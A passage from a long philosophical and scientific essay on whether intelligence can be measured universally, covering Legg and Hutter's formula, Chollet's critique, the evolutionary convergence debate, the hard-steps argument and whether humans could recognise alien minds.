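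Mathematicians usually don't worry about the choice of machine, because any universal machine can run a program that imitates any other. Switching machines therefore changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described. A few bits hardly matter for a file of a million bits, but they matter in this formula because K is an exponent. No K in the example changed by more than four bits, but a four-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 16.

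Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose among simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect could be. They proved that for any agent that a computer program could implement, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. They also proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost 0 on another machine where some other agent scores almost 1. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

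The proof about AIXI uses a trick that also works on the two agents in the example. Suppose the learner always begins by pressing the left lever and the chess program always begins with the right. We can invent an environment where pressing left first leads to "hell", with no reward ever, and pressing right first leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. If we choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight, the learner can't score more than 0.001 and the chess program can't score less than 0.999, however well or badly they do in all the other environments.

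*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that the right choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment we like. A single environment can't test intelligence, at least if it involves no chance. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves this with a second agent that ignores everything around it and earns exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's moves from a list.

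Nobody would seriously choose a machine built around heaven and hell, and Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. They describe how Markus Müller tried to assign each machine a probability based on how short a program other machines need to imitate it, and found that no stable set of probabilities exists. We could require a machine to be able to imitate some standard machine with a short program, but somebody would have to choose the standard. The rule also would not exclude much, since even the weights in the heaven-and-hell example amount to making the program for every other environment only about ten bits longer.

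Less artificial choices of reference machine also affect the measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that a machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe as lists, while one like Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. A very simple machine would give more weight to small abstract problems, rather like the number sequences and logic puzzles in some IQ tests, so the most neutral-looking choice would produce a test much like those people have already designed.

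Legg and Hutter's formula also began with definitions of human intelligence, but that alone does not make it human-centred. People first understood temperature through their own skin, and physics later defined it without reference to sensation. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, compare most existing intelligence tests to early thermometers, which people built before they knew exactly what they were measuring. But mercury and alcohol thermometers gave broadly the same readings, which was a good reason to think there was one thing to measure. With Legg and Hutter's formula, changing the reference machine can completely reverse which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

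### Testing something that isn't software

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter intended the formula as a definition and left turning it into a test to later work.

Legg and Veness built an approximation of the universal intelligence measure. They generated random programs in a language with only eight basic commands, ran an agent in the environment that each program produced, and averaged the rewards. Short programs turn up more often than long ones when the bits are random, so simple environments got more weight. Some programs never finish, and no method can always identify them in advance, so the researchers discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90 percent of the programs stayed within the limit. This works for software, which can play thousands of meaningless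 games without getting bored or hungry, but it would be much harder to do with an animal such as an octopus.

The weights also leave out most of what an animal does. Alexander points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those with a K of 100 or less. A hundred bits is about as much information as 12 typed characters. Describing a coral reef, with its currents, prey and predators, would surely take far more, so an animal's skill at living on one would add practically nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent that learns well in simple environments will often learn well in complicated ones. That may be true of a general learning program, but animals have evolved for particular habitats, and many do badly at simple tasks that don't suit their bodies.

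In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and the economist Charles Manski (2025) reject the reasoning behind the weights. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in very different ways. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple and complex things exist side by side, since elementary particles combine into planets and people combine into nations.

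The complaint about vagueness is a little unfair, because K gives simplicity an exact meaning once someone has chosen a machine. The complaint about likelihood is stronger. Legg and Hutter defend their preference for simplicity with a story about a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After 12 rounds, any sensible player would say yes again, even if, unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. The story supports betting on simple patterns when we know nothing else. But an animal usually does know something else, because evolution has prepared it for the world it lives in. How often it will meet a problem depends on that world, and the length of a computer program predicts this poorly.

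The formula also requires a reward and a clear boundary between the agent and everything else. With crazy ants, researchers could at least choose whether to test one insect or a group. On another world, they might not know which parts of a living mat or a swarm belonged together.

Rewards are at least as difficult. Legg and Hutter admit that a reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents. They say a more accurate framework would separate the goals from the environment, but they combine the two for convenience. They can't let the agent set its own rewards, because it could award itself the maximum. With a rat, the experimenter can choose food and be fairly sure the rat wants it. An alien that didn't want what we offered would score badly however intelligent it was, and we might not be able to tell its indifference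 from stupidity.

### No free lunch

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet argues that the search for an absolute scale is a mistake because an ability is always relative to a set of tasks. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally.

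Suppose a lamp flashes twice, each time red or green, and two observers try to predict the second flash from the first. One always expects the same colour again, and the other always expects a change. Each is right about two of the four possible sequences (red-red, red-green, green-red and green-green). Even with longer sequences, a brilliant observer and a foolish one would do equally well on average if every sequence were equally likely. An observer can do better than chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and its way of predicting happens to suit those.

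Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't count all environments equally. They are right, and Chollet agrees that equal counting doesn't describe our universe, whose physical laws make some tasks far more relevant than others. The theorem shows that any useful measure must include some assumption about which tasks matter, but it doesn't prove that intelligence is relative to humans. Legg and Hutter make that assumption when they weight environments by simplicity and choose a reference machine, while Chollet would rather make it openly.

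His other argument is that human intelligence is much less general than humans think. He compares it with physical fitness. If we tested people at sprinting, marathons, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, those who did well at one would tend to do well at the others, so we could calculate a general factor of fitness, just as psychologists calculate g from mental tests. But the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus or between the stars. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna and can also climb Everest, but they are unfit for nearly everywhere in the universe.

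Chollet thinks the same is true of human minds. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, probably because it resembles finding their way around. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule, going to the farthest remaining point each time. They fit flat shapes together easily, have more trouble with solid ones, and can't really do it in four dimensions. IQ tests don't reveal these limits, because there is no point in giving people a test that nobody can do.

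He also thinks people overlook intelligence in anything unlike themselves, and gives octopus camouflage as an example. But he argues that the value of one set of tasks over another is entirely subjective, and that we wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with ours. He concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

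This conclusion goes further than his arguments, which show that we need some set of tasks but not that it has to be a human one. He chose human tasks because he thinks they are the only ones people can meaningfully assess at present. That was sensible for his purpose of measuring progress towards machines with humanlike abilities, but biologists already assess other kinds of task. Rock ants choose between cavities by darkness, and although people design the experiments, researchers can still measure how well the ants choose without using human performance as the standard.

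Chollet's comparison with fitness supports this view better than it supports his own. A vet can judge a horse by how it gallops and a salmon by how it swims upstream, without testing either on human exercises. But the vet can't then say whether the horse is fitter than the salmon. If we judge each species by tasks from its own life, we usually lose the ability to rank species against each other, which Legg and Hutter wanted their formula to provide.

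Chollet's definition of intelligence is useful even without the human frame. He treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, after allowing for prior knowledge, practice and the difficulty of the tasks. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. This would help us judge an octopus opening a jar, because an animal that already has the right hunting technique deserves less credit than one that has to work it out. But we would need to know what the animal was born knowing. That is hard to discover in an octopus and would be harder in an alien, because we would have no relatives to compare it with.

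### One task, many interfaces

The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, like Legg and Hutter, hope for a universal test of intelligence. Their approach belongs to universal psychometrics, which *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes as measuring the cognitive abilities of any individual or group, whether living, artificial or a mixture of the two. Legg and Veness note that the first such test, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010, was meant to work even for extraterrestrial life.

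Supporters of this approach think human tests work well only because they are specialised for humans. In 2003 Dowe and Pritika Sanghi wrote a small program that did relatively well on many IQ tests, though it was plainly not intelligent and had none of the other abilities that people with good scores usually have.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo separate the task from the interface, which is how the subject receives information and gives its answers. The task must be exactly the same for every subject, but the interface should suit each one. Beck did something like this when he raised the strings for his gibbons. The interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide anything the subject needs. The test should start with very simple problems, then adjust their difficulty and speed to suit the subject's performance. If nobody knows which settings suit a subject, the testers should try many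 and use the best result.

Their examples from medicine show why this matters. Doctors thought that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until people realised she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley, a Canadian patient, also seemed vegetative until researchers scanned his brain and found he could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things. Both patients could hear and think but could not reply in the usual way. Finding the right interface took a long time even though everyone involved was human. With an alien, testers would have to guess which senses it used, how fast it reacted and what it wanted. They could never try every possible interface, so a low score might always be due to the test, as Macphail argued about vertebrates.

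Researchers in universal psychometrics have also had trouble avoiding humans as the yardstick. They gave a prototype test to people and to simple learning programs, with the same exercises but a different interface for each. The people did not clearly do better, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. They had good reasons to suspect it, since the patterns were simple, the test did not adapt to the subject, and it included no social behaviour. But the result looked wrong in the first place because everybody was confident that people were more intelligent than those programs. That was surely true, but it meant that humans were still the standard for checking a test that was supposed to work without them.

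A new test of intelligence has to match at least some judgments people already make, or we would have no reason to think it measured intelligence. Legg and Hutter support their formula by showing that it ranks simple agents in the order we would expect. Human judgment can therefore be the starting point for a test without being its standard, much as early thermometer makers could check that boiling water gave a higher reading than ice. The test becomes valuable when its result conflicts with our judgment in another case and we trust it enough to reconsider.

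### Bias or honesty?

Alexander offers a way to handle unavoidable choices in defining intelligence. He treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward there. The result depends on how we count the votes, and he deliberately leaves the counting rule open. One agent may beat another under one rule and lose under a different one, which he thinks is right because different rules may measure different kinds of intelligence. His method can't be used as a practical test, because mathematicians have proved that the rules he needs exist but that nobody can write one down. But his advice to leave arbitrary choices visible, instead of hiding them inside a definition, applies to any test.

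By that standard, declaring a human frame is more honest than claiming a universal one while leaving its reference machine unexplained. If researchers say that they measured how well an animal learned 20 tasks that matter to people, others can see what was left out and add their own tasks. The result might be exactly what we need for judging whether we could work with the animal or teach it something. To predict how the animal would cope with a change in its own ocean, researchers would need tasks taken from that ocean.

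Judging intelligence by human standards becomes a bias when people forget to mention the standard. Suppose an animal under the ice of Europa scored 3 out of 10 on tasks that matter to humans. That would be a fair report, but someone would soon shorten it to "it isn't very intelligent", and people who read only the short version would take it as a judgment of everything the animal can do.

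## Would minds that evolved elsewhere resemble ours?

We could learn much more from an animal's score on human tasks if minds everywhere had roughly the same abilities. If an animal from Europa learned quickly, we could then guess that it also planned ahead and cooperated, as people do. But if those abilities occur together in humans only because of what happened to our ancestors, we could infer little about the animal's other abilities from a good score on one task.

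Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a category whose members share enough underlying structure that learning about some helps us predict what the rest are like. Gold is the usual example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for all pure gold, including any on other planets. "Things that weigh more than a kilogram" is not a natural kind, because studying one member, such as a brick, tells us little about another, such as a cat.

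Few people would expect intelligence to be as clearly defined a category as gold. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a looser kind of category, often called a property cluster, in which features tend to occur together because something keeps them together, though no single feature is essential. Tigers, for example, usually have stripes and four legs, and eat meat. A tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, and we can predict a good deal about a tiger we have never seen.

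People who disagree about whether alien minds would resemble ours largely disagree about why human mental abilities occur together. One possibility is that we have this combination of abilities because we inherited it from common ancestors. Tigers resemble each other for that reason, and we would not expect to find tigers on another planet. The other possibility is that the abilities occur together because of constraints that apply everywhere, much as physics explains why birds and bats both have wings. In that case, we would expect minds that evolved elsewhere to combine similar abilities.

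### Problems that every mind would face

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought we could talk to aliens because they would think as we do. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) pointed out that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argued that a mind needs the concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage time. He expected intelligent aliens to break hard problems into easier ones, remember what had worked and have symbols for causes.

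He also thought that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that almost every search will find them. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short table of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly added one symbol to a string, which is a basic form of counting.

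Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number, their difference, 6, would have to be zero. Then 4 plus 5 would equal 3, and the system would be useless for counting sheep. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either exactly arithmetic or vastly more complicated.

This is persuasive for arithmetic, but Minsky ran no such experiment on things, causes and goals, and he called his own arguments "very weak". As evidence that minds look for causes, he noted that English speakers say "it" will rain, as though something were responsible, but Italian speakers don't use an "it". A house-hunting ant colony also deals well with limited time and space, and nobody has found that it has symbols for its goals. Minsky would have replied that the ants are not intelligent, because he reserved the word for solving new problems quickly, unlike evolution, which needed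 "a trillion bird-years" to discover flight. Defining intelligence this way makes alien minds seem more like ours, partly because it excludes minds that work differently.

In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the psychologists Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller (2017) argue that food and mates will be patchy on any world, partly because living things reproduce close to where they live. An animal must therefore keep deciding whether to stay in a patch or look for another. The best rule is to leave when the patch yields less than the animal could get on average by moving on, counting travel time. If a bird is finding six berries a minute in a bush but usually averages eight, including the flights between bushes, it should leave.

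People come close to following this rule in a computer game where they fish in a series of ponds. They do something similar when asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes, naming big cats, for example, until they slow down and then switching to pets. In another experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch of a spatial search also stayed longer with each patch of memory in a word puzzle. Todd and Miller suggest that mechanisms for finding food later evolved into mechanisms for searching memory, and that alien minds would often develop in the same way, solving physical problems first, then social ones, then abstract ones. They think aliens might hoard ideas as they once hoarded food, even though sharing an idea doesn't mean losing it.

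The rule about patches probably holds on other worlds. But many animals follow something like it, including some that nobody credits with reasoning or language, so an alien that follows it may have neither. Some of the evidence that memory search evolved from food search involves dopamine, a brain chemical that Earth's animals share and aliens might not have. Todd and Miller expect most intelligent aliens to come from species that live in groups, but the octopus is intelligent and solitary, which makes this doubtful.

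### How often does evolution repeat itself?

In the Nautilus interview *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection should operate on other planets too, because it operates wherever living things vary, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates. Complex life can't appear all at once, and the only known way to build up complexity is for some forms to survive and others to die out. Kershenbaum uses this argument to rule out the superintelligent gas cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. He can't see what less intelligent cloud it would have evolved from, or what use a little more intelligence would have been to a cloud in space.

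He adds that physics allows few solutions to problems such as flight. Animals can move through the air by jumping, using wings, floating, or in a handful of other ways, so he expects wings elsewhere. He is more cautious about minds. He expects any planet with complex life to have a range of intelligences suited to different ways of living, and says many planets could be "swarming with dolphins" that never build a radio. Natural selection also produced grasses, so knowing that it operates on another planet would not tell us what kind of minds to expect there.

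The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris goes much further. His book *The Runes of Evolution* argues that convergence occurs at every level of life (University of Cambridge, *Map of life predicts ET*). Octopuses and humans separately evolved similar camera-like eyes, and lemurs and extinct marsupials both evolved to feed like woodpeckers. He thinks limbs, brains and intelligence would be "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet. *Meeting the Aliens* (Conway Morris, 2024) puts intelligence on a par with eusociality, the division of a colony into breeders and helpers, which evolved many times in insects and also in mammals. He even regards mass extinctions as speeding up what would have happened anyway (Conway Morris, 2022, *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*).

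Conway Morris admits that this leaves him with a puzzle, because nobody has found any aliens. "We should not be alone, but we are," he says. Astronomers have searched too little of the sky for this to count heavily against him. The greater difficulty is that his evidence concerns single traits. Eyes have evolved dozens of times, and octopuses and some birds play, as people do. But play is only one of the things that go with human intelligence, and no species except ours has built a radio.

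### The elephant's nose

George Gaylord Simpson, another palaeontologist, argued the opposite in a 1964 article on the "nonprevalence of humanoids". He thought humans were the product of a long chain of particular events that would not happen again. This is a good reason not to expect *Homo sapiens* elsewhere, but SETI doesn't depend on finding our species. The astronomer Carl Sagan said it was looking for the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creatures that can build radio telescopes. He thought there might be many routes to such creatures, each unlikely, but with a substantial combined chance.

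The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver also criticised Sagan's version. Drake had told him that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily more capable. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), Lineweaver answers that if we pick a species with an extreme trait and trace its ancestors, we will almost always find the trait growing. The ancestors of elephants would show a steady trend towards longer noses, but that would not mean evolution favours trunks in general. He argues that most lineages that split from ours kept about the same relative brain size.

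Lineweaver thinks the large brains of birds and dolphins, the obvious candidates for separate evolution, are less independent of ours than they look. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and the genes that regulated the brain's growth. Even animals that evolved eyes separately, over roughly the past 500 million years, shared the previous 3.5 billion years of evolution, so they have been independent for only about an eighth of their history.

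He also says that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved on separate continents. This is one of the better tests available. South America was an island for most of the past 65 million years, and monkeys have lived there for at least 25 million. They started with brains much like those of our ancestors, and some capuchins crack nuts with stones, but none of them learned to make fire. Other mammals there did independently evolve forms found elsewhere, including a sabre-toothed hunter much like the sabre-toothed cats. Still, Earth has had only a few isolated continents, so the sample is small.

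Lineweaver's last objection is that Sagan's group, which has only one known member, is defined too narrowly to include chimpanzees, so it is unreasonable to expect aliens to belong to it. He adds that our closest relatives, mentally as well as genetically, must be here on Earth. But a species' closest relatives aren't always the most similar in what they do. A bat flies like a bird, though it is more closely related to a whale. The bigger problem with Sagan's group is that we can't learn from one member which features go together. Humans have language, hands, fire and large-scale cooperation, and with no second case we can't tell how many of these a radio-building species needs.

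Barton and Barrett's view that thinking can't be separated from the body raises a further doubt. They cite an experiment in which monkeys watched a person pretend to pass food from one hand to the other. Whether the trick fooled them depended on their thumbs. Marmosets, which cannot bring thumb and fingers together as we do, mostly saw through it. Similarly, a baby who keeps searching for a toy in its old hiding place may look in the right place when standing up or with weights on its arms. If thinking depends this much on the body, an alien with a different body could solve the same problem as a person and fail at others that a person would find similar.

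Barton and Barrett accept one pattern that might hold elsewhere. Complex central brains evolved separately in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders), which are also the animals that move in complicated ways. An alien that chased its food would probably need something to coordinate its movements, whatever its body was made of.

### Clever aliens without the human package

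Anna Dornhaus, a biologist at the University of Arizona, takes a position between the two camps. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* (2026), she expects problem-solving to be common wherever there is life, but the human combination of abilities to be very rare.

Her argument about problem-solving is based on the trade-offs of learning. Some cactus bees in the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus and hatch knowing what its flowers look like. A young bumblebee spends a lot of time learning what a flower is, but it can then feed from almost any kind. Learning is worthwhile when the environment changes too much for built-in behaviour to work, but not so fast that what an animal learns is soon out of date. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water, where there are few reliable ones, are not.

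Conditions like these should exist on many worlds, but the skills that evolve depend on how each species lives, and astronomers can't work that out from a planet's temperature or chemistry. A species can also have one skill and lack a closely related one. For example, a reed warbler can spot a cuckoo's egg that looks almost exactly like its own, but if the egg hatches, the warbler will feed a chick that looks nothing like its own. So even if aliens are often clever, we would have to study each species to find out what it was clever at.

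Dornhaus describes humans as combining unusually flexible and abstract thought with cooperation in large societies of mostly unrelated people. Together these traits made possible language and a culture in which each generation builds on the last. Other animals have some of the traits, but none has anything like the full combination. To show how unlikely this combination is, Dornhaus points out that only one of roughly 10 million species has it, and that it was absent for more than 99.99 percent of Earth's history.

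Neither number is strong evidence. Species are not independent trials, since thousands of related beetle species are not thousands of separate chances for humans to evolve, and Dornhaus concedes that we can't estimate the probability even roughly. The late appearance of humans is also evidence that they were improbable only if they could have appeared much earlier.

### Is the human brain a peacock's tail?

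Dornhaus suggests why the package is so rare. Many large mammals live on the African savannah, and many primates live in groups, but only one lineage became human. Early humans also don't seem to have become more numerous as their brains grew. She therefore thinks the most plausible cause is sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates, even if it doesn't help its owner survive. A trait that evolved this way could grow quickly, burden its owner and look unlike anything in related species, as a peacock's tail does.

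She also requires such explanations to predict how intelligent a species will be before anyone has studied it. Sexual selection doesn't do this, because choosy mates are common among birds and mammals and the theory can't predict which species will prefer brains instead of antlers or songs. Dornhaus suggests that primates were predisposed to prefer brains, but that doesn't explain the other primates. Todd and Miller use the same theory, which Miller helped to develop, and expect sexual selection to drive the evolution of intelligence "across many worlds". If one theory can support both forecasts, it gives us no reason to choose between them.

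The human evidence is mixed as well. Peahens don't have the long train of feathers, and males grow it only as they mature. But women and men are about equally intelligent, and a child's brain reaches roughly 90 percent of its adult size by age six. Supporters can reply that both sexes choose their partners and that it takes a good brain to judge another, but the early brain growth is harder for them to explain. Intelligence also has uses besides courtship, such as cooking, making weapons and teaching children which plants are poisonous.

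Mate choice may still have played some part. In a 2019 experiment, female budgerigars came to prefer males they had initially liked less after seeing them open puzzle boxes. So animals can choose mates for their problem-solving, although budgerigars have not evolved anything like the human package. Dornhaus's claim that the package is rare doesn't depend on this explanation, as she says.

### Did humans arrive late because they were unlikely?

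The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 from the timing of human evolution that creatures like us are rare. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the 10 billion years or so that the Sun will shine steadily. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared when the Earth was younger. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so it evolves on only a few lucky planets, and late on most of those.

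His argument assumes that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing n steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the planets that succeed, the last step therefore comes, on average, n ÷ (n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step and five-sixths of the way for five. Scientists now expect Earth to remain habitable for only about another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so humans arrived 70 to 80 percent of the way through. That would fit two to four hard steps.

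Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these steps were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But a step could have happened several times and left only one surviving line of descendants. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought the event was unique. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have heard of them.

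The first organisms to take a step may also have prevented others from following. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later, and humans may have helped to drive out the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues also explain the timing of humans' appearance by the slow build-up of oxygen. People can't live permanently where oxygen is below about 53 to 59 percent of its present level, and Earth's air seems to have stayed above that for only about the past 400 million years. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88 percent of the present level. On this view, humans could not have appeared in the first nine-tenths of Earth's history, however probable they were.

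This weakens Carter's argument and Dornhaus's second number, since both rest on the assumption that a late arrival is a sign of improbability. It doesn't show that humans were likely, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their account also doesn't explain why, as far as we know, nothing built a radio in the hundreds of millions of years when oxygen was plentiful before humans appeared. Humans can't have blocked their rivals before humans existed, or in South America before they arrived there. The astronomer David Kipping analysed the timing by another method and found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges, according to Centauri Dreams.

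### One tree of life

Everyone in this debate relies on evidence from one planet. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so even octopuses and humans are distant cousins, and Mills and colleagues note that the electrical signalling their neurons use goes back to microbes. The forty separate origins of the eye therefore can't be counted as forty independent experiments, because their similarities may reflect shared ancestry and a shared environment.

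Sceptics such as Simpson and Lineweaver also generalise from one planet. They infer that human-like minds are rare, but they can't know whether Earth is typical. Another planet might have had more oxygen sooner, or ocean animals with better hands. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* points out that the strongest pressures on a species come from other organisms, such as predators and parasites. So even a planet with the same rocks, air and sunlight as ours could have posed quite different problems for its animals.

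The evidence so far supports treating intelligence, in the cognitive sense, as a loose cluster of complicated movement, central control and some ability to learn. It gives little support for adding language and technology to that cluster, because we have seen the full combination only once. Life with a separate origin would be better evidence than any number of further cases from Earth. If animals under the ice of Europa had a different chemistry and still learned from experience, learning would start to look like a feature of active life in general. If they used our genetic code, they would probably be distant relatives whose ancestors were perhaps carried there by a meteorite, and we would still have only one tree of life to study.

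## Would we recognise an alien intelligence if we met one?

Nobody could find out whether an animal from Europa thinks as we do without first noticing that it thinks at all. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that we would notice. Their argument is short:

1. We recognise intelligence by signs that we know from human beings, such as tools, speech and radio signals.
2. An alien intelligence might show none of these signs.
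3. Therefore, we might meet an alien intelligence and fail to recognise it.

Premise 1 describes the people who plan searches fairly well. *A Philosophical Approach to CETI* (Pasha, 2025), a master's thesis on communicating with extraterrestrial intelligence, compares collections of papers from 1974 and 2024. Most contributors to the older collection expected aliens to develop technology like ours, such as radio telescopes, and nearly all the papers in the newer one make the same assumption. Pasha thinks this has misguided the whole field. That seems too harsh, because an astronomer can listen for radio signals without believing that every intelligent species sends them. Premise 2 is easy to accept, since octopuses and ant colonies solve problems without speech or radio.

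We might miss an alien intelligence because of the instruments and tests we happen to use. A stronger claim is that no human could ever recognise it, whatever instruments we built. That would be true only if human-like signs of intelligence were the only ones we could ever learn to recognise, and the aliens showed none of them.

People have learned to read at least one sign used by another species, the dance a honeybee performs on the comb when she returns to the hive after finding food. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch moved dishes of sugar water around and watched how the dances changed. He worked out that the angle of the dance gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and that its duration gives the distance. Beekeepers had seen these dances long before anyone knew what they meant. Bees share our sun and like sugar as we do, so this doesn't refute the strong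 claim that we could never read an alien's signs, but it is a reason not to assume that every sign we can't read now will stay unreadable.

### Human concepts for alien minds

In *The Anthropocentric Predicament and the Search for Extra-terrestrial Intelligence*, the philosopher Lee Werth (1998) gives the bluntest version of the strong claim. He argues that human concepts are hopelessly "earthbound", and that we will not recognise alien intelligence unless another planet happens to repeat Earth's evolutionary history. Yet octopuses did not repeat our history, and biologists recognised their intelligence. Werth could reply that octopuses shared most of that history with us, but nobody knows how much shared history is needed for recognition.

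The astronomer Jean Schneider (2011) argues in *Philosophy and problems of the definition of Extraterrestrial Life* that defining alien intelligence is paradoxical, because it means describing something non-human in human concepts. He compares this to Zeno's paradox about motion. A moving arrow is in one fixed position at each instant, so a list of its positions seems to leave out the motion. Schneider thinks human concepts similarly leave out whatever is alien about an alien mind, and he calls human intelligence "a kind of prison".

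Zeno's arrow is a poor comparison, because mathematicians now describe motion very well as a relation between times and positions, and a description doesn't have to resemble what it describes. Schneider's other example, a strawberry, also works against him. People call the strawberry red, and physicists measure its light at about 675 nanometres, but light beyond about 750 nanometres has no corresponding colour. Schneider suggests that structures very different from organisms on Earth might likewise have nothing to do with what we ordinarily mean by life. Yet William Herschel discovered light beyond the red in 1800 without having a colour word for it, when a thermometer he had put just past the end of a spectrum warmed up.

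Schneider is more persuasive about words. Scientists can define a new term such as "pulsar" however they like, but an old one such as "life" keeps its everyday associations. "Intelligence" is an old word too. The 2018 SETI committee defined it by technology, but people who hear that astronomers have found intelligent life will still imagine somebody they could talk to.

Carl Sagan thought we could talk to aliens through science, which he called "the Greek of the interstellar Rosetta Stone", since the laws of physics are the same for everyone. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher disagreed in *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985), arguing that science always comes from an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so it depends on their bodies and societies as well as on the world. He thought intelligent aliens might never develop science, and if they did, we could no more understand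 it than the science of our own remote future.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford imagined the science of alien sea creatures, who might compare sizes without ever counting anything. They would know nothing of combustion or crystals, but the behaviour of flowing water would be as obvious to them as gravity is to us. Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, quotes this passage and notes Benford's comparison with Aristotle, who would have had no views on quantum physics because his world contained no quanta.

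Rescher may well be right about alien science, but we might recognise a mind without understanding its science. Nobody can read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, yet archaeologists have no doubt that it is writing. It helps that human scribes wrote it. But Benford's creatures might also herd fish, repair their shelters and learn to avoid our submarines, and we could notice all of this without understanding their physics.

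### The ocean of Solaris

The usual illustration of the strong claim is *Solaris*, a 1961 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Generations of scientists try to make contact with an ocean that covers a distant planet and seems to be alive. When they lower electronic instruments into the water, the ocean remodels the instruments and sends back many signals, but never reacts in the same way twice. The scientists establish a discipline, solaristics, which fails to produce "a single indisputable conclusion".

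Stanisław Lem wrote of "the myth of our cognitive universality", meaning the belief that we are ready to understand anything we might encounter. In his novel *His Master's Voice* (1967), people receive what may be a message from the stars but can't settle whether it is a message.

*Solaris* supports the strong claim less well than its reputation suggests. The scientists don't understand the ocean, but many of them suspect that it has a mind, because it somehow steadies the planet's orbit around two suns, which ought to be unstable, and makes living copies of people from their memories. So the novel is mostly about a failure to understand an alien mind rather than to recognise it, as Rescher would have predicted. Lem's *Fiasco* (1986) illustrates the weak claim, because a human ambassador walks among mounds like termite hills and realises, though too late, that they are the aliens.

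Simons thinks Lem's pessimism goes too far. In 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle, physicists lacked the concepts to state the result in general terms. Michael Faraday and André-Marie Ampère made progress by experimenting to find out what mattered, before anyone had a proper theory. Simons expects contact with something truly alien to need the same kind of work, and it might fail. The comparison is encouraging but a little too optimistic, because a current moves a compass needle every time, while Lem's ocean doesn't respond so consistently.

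### Davidson, Nagel and minds beyond our reach

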